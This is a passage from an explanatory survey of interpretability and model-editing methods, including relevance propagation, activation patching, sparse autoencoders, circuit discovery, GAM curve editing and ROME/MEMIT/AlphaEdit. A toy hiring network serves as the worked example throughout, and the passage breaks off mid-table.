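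The method makes little use of the model's internals. Finding the pixel changes requires a gradient, which software computes by working backwards through the weights, but the result is a selection of images, and comparing pairs requires only predictions. Stock and Cisse also used LIME, a model-agnostic method, to highlight influential parts of an image. None of these techniques traced the bias to a component of the network, so a developer would know that the model has a racial bias but not where to correct it. Stock and Cisse call the reasons for the bias unclear, but suggest that Black people may appear more often in basketball pictures than in other classes. That would be a reason to examine the training data as a whole, because the basketball images on their own are balanced.

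### Extending the method to transformers

Credit for a sum is easy to divide among its terms, but transformers also multiply activations together. An attention head computes *attention weights*, which determine how much information to take from each token, and multiplies them by *values*, which carry the information. (Attention weights depend on the input, so they are activations rather than weights in the usual sense.) If either factor were zero, the product would be zero, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

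*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalization layers, which rescale activations, as the main reasons explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its version of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) instead split the relevance equally between the weights and the values. They also add a rule for the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to one.

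One test of the rules removed words from the input in order of relevance. If an explanation is good, the prediction should worsen quickly when the most relevant words are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are. Plotting the prediction for each order gives two curves, and a larger area between them means a better explanation. On next-word prediction with LLaMA 2-7b, a language model from 2023, the area was 10.9 for AttnLRP and 7.9 for CP-LRP. AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass, while measuring relevance by removing words one at a time takes a separate run for each word.

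Researchers have since found other parts of the transformer that these rules left out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions did not pass relevance through the MLPs. *Revisiting LRP* reports that earlier versions also broke conservation because they ignored *positional encoding*, the information about where each token is in the text. In a résumé, this information could matter for telling whether a job title is the applicant's current one or an old one.

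LRP also requires someone to write rules for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids much of this work by applying LRP to the record of individual operations that standard software already keeps for training. The paper calls its method "model-agnostic" because it works across architectures, but it still requires full access to the model's internals.

### Naming the units inside a layer

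Heatmaps show only the last step of LRP. LRP also assigns relevance to every unit it passes on the way back to the input, and these scores are more useful to someone planning to change the network's internals. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the calculation at a chosen layer to score the attention heads there.

A relevance score doesn't show what a unit represents. Achtibat and colleagues investigated what individual neurons represent in Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant to that prediction. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its output weights raised the probability of words about cold places and winter sports. Both findings suggest that the neuron represents cold.

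They then switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, which they had found using a prompt about children and sugar. The model now placed ice bears among the "sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the answer to a desert. The researchers had used relevance to find neurons that could change the output, but these are a few striking examples, and they did not measure what else changed.

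*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) describes *concept relevance propagation*, a method that names a unit in the network and traces its role in one decision. Researchers name the unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They then let relevance flow only through that unit to find which parts of a particular input influenced the decision through it.

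In the hiring network, the accurate name for h2 is "gap or missing certificate". It is most active for applicants with both, so a developer who looked only at them might think that h2 requires both. Tracing only the relevance that passes through h2 shows that either is enough, because April's −3 goes to her gap and Ben's goes to his missing certificate. Knowing this would give the developer a reason not to delete h2.

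Many units in large networks have no such simple name because they respond to several unrelated things, so Schnake and colleagues define concepts in the input instead. Their method, DictXAI, starts with a dictionary of patterns, such as edges at different angles or typical waveforms in a heart recording. It describes each input as a combination of a few patterns plus a remainder, then extends LRP by one step to assign relevance to the patterns.

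Developers can remove a misleading pattern before it reaches the model, which stops other components from picking it up. This may well be the better option for patterns such as copyright tags. However, it changes the input rather than the model, and it depends on having a suitable dictionary of patterns. For handwritten digits, a dictionary of about 10,000 standard edge patterns reproduced the images with almost twice the error of 800 patterns learned from the data.

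### Checking explanations by randomizing weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test heatmap methods. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, starting from the output end, and measured how much the heatmaps changed. They proposed discarding methods whose heatmaps stayed similar. LRP does poorly on this test.

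In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues defend LRP, which several of them helped develop. They accept that explanations should depend on the weights but argue that the test is a bad way to rank methods. One problem is that a method that produced random heatmaps would get an excellent score without explaining anything, because two random heatmaps have almost nothing in common.

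Their other objection is that randomizing the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers ignore part of the input, nothing after them can respond to it, so a correct explanation should give that part no relevance both before and after the randomization. In the hiring network, suppose the test changes the weights into the score from 1 and −3 to 2 and −1. April's score becomes 15, and her relevances become 14 for skill, 2 for keywords, −1 for the gap and 0 for the certificate. Skill still gets seven times as much relevance as keywords, and the certificate still gets none, because the weights into h1 and h2 haven't changed.

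Many networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, as the residual stream does in a transformer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such an image classifier, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been misleading. They also blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, and found that LRP did better than several gradient-based methods on this test.

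This is a convincing case against rejecting LRP because of the randomization test alone. The blurring results are also evidence that its heatmaps identify influential parts of an image. They are weaker evidence about the relevance of units inside the network, which a developer would use to choose a component.

### Relevance and the effect of a change

April's employment gap has a relevance of −3, and removing the gap would raise her score by 3. These numbers match because the hiring network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for such linear networks, LRP gives the same results as *leave-one-out*, which removes each input in turn and records the change in the output.

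Tracing a decision back by splitting relevance among the inputs can break down, as the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 shows. Suppose a network multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4. If each multiplication splits relevance equally, the 4 gets 12 and the other two numbers get 6 each. In a network that multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 instead. The two networks always produce the same output, and in both, setting any of the three numbers to zero would lower it by 24, far more than any of the relevance scores.

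The difference is also large in a real transformer. You et al. compared relevance with leave-one-out for BERT, an older language model, on short movie reviews. The correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, the simpler rule that AttnLRP had beaten in the earlier tests. On longer reviews, both correlations were around 0.25. AttnLRP still did slightly better on the short reviews when many words were removed in order of relevance, so the best rule depends on whether someone wants to predict the effect of one change or get a good overall ranking.

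Even when relevance matches the effect of removing an input, it may not show which weight to change. April's −3 passes through both weights that the developer tried setting to zero. Ben's −3 passes through only one of them, the weight from h2 into the score, so tracing both applicants gives the developer a reason to change the other weight. In a network with billions of weights, the developer would have to make the change and run the model again to find out whether it works.

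## Testing which components cause a behaviour

Developers can test a component without altering any weights by changing its activation during a single run and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run. This measures the component's effect, whereas relevance propagation only divides up a score. These experiments take a lot of computation in a large model, so researchers often start by checking which activations contain the relevant information.

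### Reading information from activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. The diagnostic classifier that read running totals from a network's activations was a probe. To build one, a researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier on some of the records. If it predicts the property well on the remaining records, the activations contain information about the property.

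A probe can be accurate and still mislead developers about what a component does. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants have an employment gap, another five lack the certificate, and nobody has both. A probe that predicts a gap whenever h2 is 1 is right for 95 of the 100. It is wrong about the five who, like Ben, lack the certificate but have no gap. A developer who saw only the 95 percent accuracy might conclude that h2 responds only to employment gaps.

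A probe does not show that the model uses the information it detects. For this reason, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes probes as purely correlational. It adds that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. The paper also cites earlier work in which classifiers built to detect bias relied on accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new data.

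### Removing a component

*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. If the developer sets h2 to zero, April's score rises from 5 to 8, so the deduction depends on h2.

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the activation. If the average h2 among all applicants is 0.5, replacing April's h2 with the average raises her score only to 6.5. The same replacement lowers the score of anyone who has no gap and holds the certificate, since their h2 was 0. Zero is a normal value for h2, but a component in a language model may almost never produce it. Setting that component to zero would give the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and the output could change for that reason alone, so many researchers use the average instead.

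Ablation can also pick out components that have little to do with the behaviour. Setting h1 to zero lowers April's score to −3, a far larger change than ablating h2 produces, but h1 has no connection to employment gaps. Any component the model relies on for most of its work will look important when ablated.

### Patching an activation from another run

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it takes for a different input. For April's employment gap, the procedure is:

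1. Run April's application and record her score, which is 5.
2. Run an otherwise identical application without the gap and record its h2, which is 0.
3. Run April's application again, set h2 to 0 when the network reaches it, and compute everything after it as usual.
4. Subtract the old score from the new one. The result is 8 − 5 = 3.

Ablating h2 gave the same number as patching it only because h2 happens to be 0 in the application without a gap. The two methods give different results for h1. Because h1 is 8 in both applications, patching it changes nothing, and the developer can rule it out.

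The second input determines what the experiment tests. If it had differed from April's in skill instead, patching h1 would have had an effect and patching h2 would not. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that the choice of second input largely defines the task under study.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, recommend using both ablation and patching. Ablating a component may disrupt the model without moving its output in the expected direction. Patching a component may move the output even if other components would maintain the behaviour without it.

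The activation can also come from a different model. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) copied activations from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-410M, a small language model, into the original while both processed the same text. On general-knowledge and biomedical questions, copying the activations of five components recovered more than 90 percent of the gain from fine-tuning in the likelihood of the correct answers. A developer could use this method to find which components carry the effect of earlier fine-tuning.

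### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one run on each input and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · gradient

Here a is the component's activation in the original run, a′ is its activation in the other run, and the gradient is how much the output changes per unit of change in a. For h2 this gives (0 − 1) · (−3) = 3, which is exact because the hiring network is linear.

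The estimate can fail when the network is not linear. Suppose the network's output were how far an applicant was above the pass mark of 6, or 0 for anyone below it. April would get 0, and patching h2 would raise this to 2. But a very small change in h2 would leave her at 0, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is 0 instead of 2.

The errors in real models can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the exact effects. In one of the robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

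Researchers have developed several corrections:

- *AtP* (2024) deals with attention heads that already give nearly all their attention to one token. Small changes then have almost no effect, although a full patch might redirect the attention. The method recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only after that step.
- *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the curvature of the output and estimates this with one additional calculation.
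- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in GPT-2, so patching a handful of components exactly removes much of it.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between a and a′. In the example with the pass mark, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way from h2 = 1 to h2 = 0 and −3 for the rest. The average is −2, which gives the correct effect of 2.

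Even exact effects can't simply be added up. Removing April's gap raises her score by 3, and so does patching h2, but doing both also raises it by 3, because the gap affects the score only through h2. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores to shortlist components, then patches the shortlisted ones together to measure their joint effect. This seems the right way to use the gradient estimates too.

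### Tracing gender bias through GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought this approach to the study of bias. They took it from *causal mediation analysis*, a method for finding out how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug might cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Part of the drug's effect on recovery then comes through the aspirin, the *mediator*. They treated the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as mediators between a sentence and the model's next word.

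After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent. The ratio of the two, about 0.14, was the measure of bias. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent and the ratio was about 13.1. The study compared four kinds of run:

| Run | Word in the sentence | Component's activation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | nurse |
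| Total effect | man | man |
| Direct effect | man | nurse |
| Indirect effect | nurse | man |

Each effect is the ratio's proportional change from the baseline, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Activation patching measures the indirect effect. In the hiring network, removing April's gap has a total effect of 3 points and an indirect effect through h2 of 3 points. The direct effect is 0 because her score would stay at 5 if h2 were held at 1.

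To test the neurons, the researchers combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 examples. The average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. Patching 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them. More than half of that 4 percent were in the word embeddings (the initial vectors that represent tokens) and the first layer.

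For the attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They swapped "she" for "he" and patched the attention weights. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in two of the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so patching them too cancels part of what the ten contribute.

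Testing neurons one at a time would have greatly underestimated their combined effect. In the small model, their separate effects added up to 4.0, while patching them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Their measure may exaggerate this amplification because it is based on a ratio, and changes to a ratio multiply. Forty neurons that each raised the ratio by 10 percent would have separate effects adding up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 45. However, the researchers report that their results held up under other measures.

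The study is good evidence that a small part of GPT-2 can carry most of this bias in pronouns. The main findings also held for two other models that predict the next word, but the results for models like BERT were mixed. The experiments did not test whether permanently changing these heads or neurons would make the model fairer.

### When other components compensate

A component can do all the work in a normal run and still appear unimportant when a developer removes it. Suppose the hiring network had a backup neuron:

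h4 = max(0, employment gap + missing certificate − h2)

score = h1 − 3·h2 − 3·h4

In a normal run, April's h4 is 0 and her score is still 5. If the developer sets h2 to zero, h4 rises to 1 and her score remains 5. Patching h2 alone also leaves her score at 5, because the network recomputes h4 afterwards. Her score rises to 8 only if the developer patches both h2 and h4 with their values from the application without the gap.

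Language models can compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed some attention heads, others became more important, so ablation understated what the removed heads normally did. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the effect in models of various families and sizes. The compensation was usually partial, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. One cause they identify is the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream and so can amplify the contributions of the remaining components.

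*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, where they counteract the component that researchers later remove, so "backup" may be the wrong word for some of this compensation. In the hiring network, this would mean that h2 lowered April's score by 4 points while another component, which depends on h2, raised it by 1. Ablating h2 would remove both effects, so her score would rise by only 3. Under either explanation, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component does little, so developers should also test components in groups.

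### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, as h2 does, usually because the directions for different properties overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three properties with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then changes with all three properties, so no single concept describes it.

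A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover the separate properties. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose weights they leave alone. For an activation vector a, it computes a longer list of *features* f and then uses them to rebuild a:

f = max(0, W·a + b)

â = D·f + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize |a − â|² + λ·(sum of the features). The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so only a few should be active for any one input. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the second penalty.

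In the two-neuron example, an SAE could use the three directions as the rows of W. An input with only the first property has activations (1, 0). Multiplying W by these activations gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies the property. If the first two properties occur together, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right pair but at half strength. The SAE works best when few of the overlapping properties occur at once.

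No sparse autoencoder (SAE) could split h2 into a gap feature and a certificate feature, because April's and Ben's activations are identical and an SAE can separate only cases whose activations differ.

Mueller and colleagues tested how useful such features are for finding known concepts. One test required changing a single fact that a model associates with a city, such as its continent, without changing its country or language. In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, changing selected SAE features gave the right output for the continent 64 percent of the time on average, while changing selected ordinary neurons did so 66 percent of the time. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a direction or group of directions from examples of the desired change, reached 75 percent.

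SAE features were no better than neurons in most of the other tests either. This is a serious weakness for a developer who already knows which concept to change. The tests are less informative about using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### Linking components into circuits

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that accounts for how a model performs a task. The circuit for April's penalty runs from employment gap to h2 and from h2 to the score. Describing the circuit by its connections is more precise than naming h2 alone, because it excludes the connection from missing certificate to h2.

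Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define this as:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the behaviour.

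The MIB benchmark compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks. In one, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Each method's score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score. Random circuits scored about 0.7. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, applied to connections, did best overall, scoring between 0.00 and 0.22.

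Exact patching did surprisingly badly in some cases. On the Mary and John task, it scored 0.49 (lower is better) for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small Alibaba model, while the gradient method scored 0.02. It also did worse than random selection on a model the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. They suggest they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. They also note that measuring each connection separately may not predict what happens when many are missing at once.

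*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition improved on these results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Comparing with random sets of components

Replacing any dozen components in a model will probably change its output somewhat, so a claim to have located a behaviour needs a comparison with random sets of the same size. Li and colleagues used prompts made of repeated letters to select eight attention heads in Pythia-410M. They then ablated those heads on a task where the model had to pick which of two statements had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The heads clearly matter for this task, and the evidence is stronger because the researchers selected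 them using a different kind of input.

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, got less stable results when they looked for the components behind code models' preference for Python. They tested all 15 combinations of five models and three other programming languages, and compared the set of components found for each combination (its circuit) with 30 random sets of components. When the search could keep 12 components, one combination's circuit had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction than the random sets. When it could keep 40, the circuits for that combination and five others did.

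The choice of prompts mattered even more. The measured difference between languages was about 1.6 out of a possible 2 on prompts that forced the model to choose a language at the next word, but about 0.01 on ordinary code, because the next word there rarely identifies the language. A developer who tried only one set of prompts and one limit on components could have concluded either that the preference has a clear location or that it has none, depending on which they chose.

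### Learned directions that exceed the whole

In many experiments, patching one learned direction changes the output more than patching the entire activation vector that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this larger effect can come from how the method used to learn the direction is trained. Researchers have often taken a larger effect as a sign that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly.

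In the hiring network, for example, removing April's gap changes her activations from (8, 1) to (8, 0) and raises her score by 3. A method that patches only one direction, and is trained to produce a larger effect, would tilt that direction slightly. Its patch would move her activations to about (8.16, 0.03), for a score of about 8.08. The extra effect comes from raising h1, which is unrelated to the gap.

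Tanyel and Ayvaz examined six small language models at 18,221 places where the change in input could have an effect. At 16,489 of them, DAS with its usual training objective had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector. It also changed the output at 4,300 places where whole-vector patching had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small.

They then changed only the method's objective, to matching the effect that the network itself produces. This removed most of the excess, which is convincing evidence that the objective was the main cause. DAS's good results on the city facts in MIB are less open to this objection, because half of those prompts are about a fact that should stay the same. In other cases, developers should report the effect of patching the whole vector alongside the effect of patching only the learned direction.

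### Moving an activation into a different prompt

A component may pass probing, ablation and patching tests without carrying the specific information that a developer attributes to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ablating a small set of heads damaged calculations with clock times much more than other tasks. Probes could read task information from such heads. Restoring the leading head's original activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage.

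To test whether this head determines which operation the model performs, Quirke copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the increase did not depend on the operation. None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. The tests covered only about half of the planned combinations of models and tasks, and other components might still carry the operation.

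The same control works on h2. h2 is 0 in the version of April's application without a gap, and the developer can copy that value into Ben's run. Ben has no gap either, so if h2 carried information only about gaps, his score would stay at 5. Instead, it rises to 8, because the copied value also removes the penalty for his missing certificate.

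## Editing weights directly

Patching h2 changes only one run because it leaves the weights as they were. To remove the penalty for everyone with an employment gap, the developer has to change the weights. *Model editing* means changing selected weights directly to alter a specific behaviour. It is easiest in models whose parts people can understand.

### Redrawing a curve in an additive model

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

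g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a constant, and the curve f_j shows how many points feature j contributes at each of its values. The function g converts the prediction to a scale where points can be added, usually log odds if the prediction is a probability.

An additive hiring model would have one curve for the employment gap and another for the missing certificate. If the developer flattened the employment gap curve, April's score would rise to 8 and Ben's would stay at 5. The developer would not need to check whether that curve also represented other features, because each curve represents only one.

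In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) present GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves on screen. They tried it on a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, using records of 14,199 patients. Earlier researchers had found that this model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than patients without it. The likely reason is that hospitals treated asthma patients sooner and more intensively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might therefore deny asthma patients the care that had kept their risk low.

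The team removed asthma's contribution, so the model now treats these patients as average. They call this a conservative edit, since asthma patients may be at higher risk. The old records can't be used to check this, because the asthma patients in them had already received the extra care. Asthma did predict survival in those records, so a correct edit could lower the accuracy measured on them.

In another odd feature of the age curve, predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients, which lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But the edit affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the check, and the model wrongly classed two more of them as high risk. The 28 were disproportionately women.

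Developers can understand a model's curve and still disagree about what it should look like. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model that gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since these applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a model should not punish people for having no debt. Another participant worried about how easy the tool made such edits: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

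### Making a curve go in one direction

Speith and colleagues give monotonicity as an example of a property a developer might change a system to achieve. A model is *monotonic* in a feature if raising that feature, while holding everything else fixed, never moves the prediction in the wrong direction. In hiring, for example, more skill should never lower a candidate's score.

In an additive model, a developer can enforce this after training with *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest curve that never goes down. Suppose the curve for skill gives 1, 3, 2 and 4 points at four successive levels. Because the curve drops from 3 to 2, the procedure replaces both values with their average, and the curve becomes 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. GAM Changer weights the average by the number of people at each level. With three people at the second level and one at the third, both values would become 2.75.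 *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) notes that, of all curves that never go down, the result has the smallest squared difference from the original.

Keeping edits small can matter because part of an odd-looking curve may be right. In a model of sepsis risk in children, Wang and colleagues wanted risk to rise steadily with breathing rate. Isotonic regression removed the dips in the curve but kept a plateau at moderately raised rates. A straight line would have removed both. The plateau may be right because these rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't have sepsis.

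Other models need the constraint during training. *Gradient boosting* adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. When a tree splits applicants into lower and higher skill, a library such as XGBoost accepts the split only if the higher-skill branch scores at least as high, and it limits the scores that later branches can give. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) describes another approach, which adds a penalty to the training objective in proportion to the violations. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

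Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints worsened predictions on five credit datasets with three boosting libraries. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, fell by about 0.1 percent on more than 800,000 Lending Club loans with three of eight features constrained. It fell by 2.4 percent on about 7,000 records of Polish companies with 41 of 64 features constrained. The Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, got 12.9 percent worse on the Polish data. A lender who only ranks borrowers could probably accept these losses, but one who uses the probabilities to set interest rates might not.

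Sometimes the constraint doesn't measurably reduce performance. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) describes models that predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Two ordinary models trained on the same records both predicted better survival at some later cancer stages than at earlier ones, but their curves looked very different. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should affect survival in a consistent direction and built the answers into the model, without loss of performance. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a constraint may select one that also makes clinical sense.

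Monotonicity does not make a model fair. The original hiring network is already monotonic, because skill and keywords only raise a score and a gap or a missing certificate only lowers it. April's deduction is consistent with monotonicity. The developer would have to require that a gap never lower a score, which is a decision about what should count in hiring.

### Treating a layer as stored keys and values

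A large language model has no separate curve to redraw. Many editing methods instead treat part of an MLP as a memory. The MLP's first weight matrix and its non-linear function produce the neuron activations, which serve as a *key* k. The second matrix W turns the key into a *value* v, which the MLP adds to the residual stream:

W·k = v

For the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key would represent the Space Needle, and the value would carry facts about it, including that it is in Seattle.

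Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this view on GPT-2 XL with a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored activations one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They therefore chose to edit a middle-layer MLP, although later work found that this kind of tracing doesn't predict the best layer.

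Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces one fact in three steps. To move the Space Needle to Paris, for example:

1. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activations to get the key k.
2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, while changing as little as possible what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
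3. Change W so that it turns k into v.

The formula for the last step is:

W_new = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate the matrix C, which records the keys that are common in ordinary text. The edit is called "rank-one" because the change in W is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand if C is the identity matrix, which leaves k unchanged. Let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. The key (1, 0) currently gives the value (1, 0), and we want (3, 1). The difference is (2, 1), and kᵀk is 1, so the formula adds [[2, 0], [1, 0]] to W. The edited matrix is [[3, 2], [1, 1]], which gives (3, 1) for the same key.

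The key (0, 1) gives (2, 1) both before and after the edit, because it has nothing in common with (1, 0). But the key (1, 1) overlaps with (1, 0), and its value moves from (3, 1) to (5, 2). With C as the identity, the value of any other key q changes by:

(v − Wk) · (k·q) / (k·k)

So the more another fact's key overlaps with the edited one, the more its value moves.

This formula can also produce the developer's careful edit to the hiring network. The matrix that turns the four inputs into h1 and h2 has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). If the key is an employment gap alone, (0, 0, 1, 0), and the wanted value is (0, 0), the formula sets the weight from employment gap into h2 to zero and changes nothing else.

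If April's whole application, (7, 1, 1, 0), were the key, the wanted value would be (8, 0), and April would get her 8 points. But most of that key is her skill score, so the edit would mainly make h2 fall as skill rises. Ben's skill is 8, so his score would rise from 5 to about 8.3, and he would wrongly pass without the certificate. The matrix C reduces this problem. If nearly all applications have high skill scores, C⁻¹ moves most of the change away from skill and towards what is unusual about April's application.

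### Deleting neurons and attention heads

*Pruning* makes an ablation permanent by deleting a component or setting its weights to zero. Developers often prune models to make them smaller, but can also prune a component that seems to cause an unwanted behaviour. When h2 is pruned, April's penalty disappears and Ben passes.

Pruning a neuron is cruder than making a rank-one edit. Each neuron writes through one column of W, so pruning the first neuron in the matrix example leaves [[0, 2], [0, 1]], and the key (1, 0) now gives (0, 0). Pruning cannot make this key give (3, 1), because it can only remove contributions. It also removes the neuron's whole contribution to every other key, even keys that have little to do with the target.

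Attention heads raise the same difficulty. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so pruning a head removes one term from that sum for every token in every prompt. Pruning the ten heads in GPT-2 that carried as much pronoun bias as all 144 could reduce that bias, but those heads may also help the model work out whom a pronoun refers to, and that help would be lost too. Other components may compensate for a deleted head, which would bring back part of the bias.

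In an additive model, by contrast, deletion is precise because each term belongs to one feature. The data scientists who tried GAM Changer gave its deletion tool the highest possible rating. One of them uses deletion to keep missing values from raising or lowering an applicant's score.

### Protecting other knowledge

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, its successor, edits many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its basic formula as:

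Δ = (V₁ − W·K₁)·K₁ᵀ·(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, V₁ holds their new values, and K₀ holds the keys of knowledge to preserve, usually from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. The formula minimizes the total squared error on both sets, so when they conflict, the edit loses some accuracy on each.

In the matrix example, suppose we want to preserve the values of both (0, 1) and (1, 1). MEMIT's formula moves the value of (1, 0) only two thirds of the way to (3, 1) and shifts the other two values by a third of the intended change.

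AlphaEdit, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, doesn't make this compromise. It allows changes only in the *null space* of the preserved keys, which means directions that have no overlap with any of them. A matrix P projects the change onto those directions, so that:

Δ·P·K₀ = 0

The preserved keys then give exactly the same values as before. If (1, 1) is the only key to preserve, the allowed direction is (1, −1), and the edited matrix becomes [[3, 0], [1, 0]] (leaving out a term that keeps changes small):

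| Key | Original value | After the rank-one edit | After an edit that preserves (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
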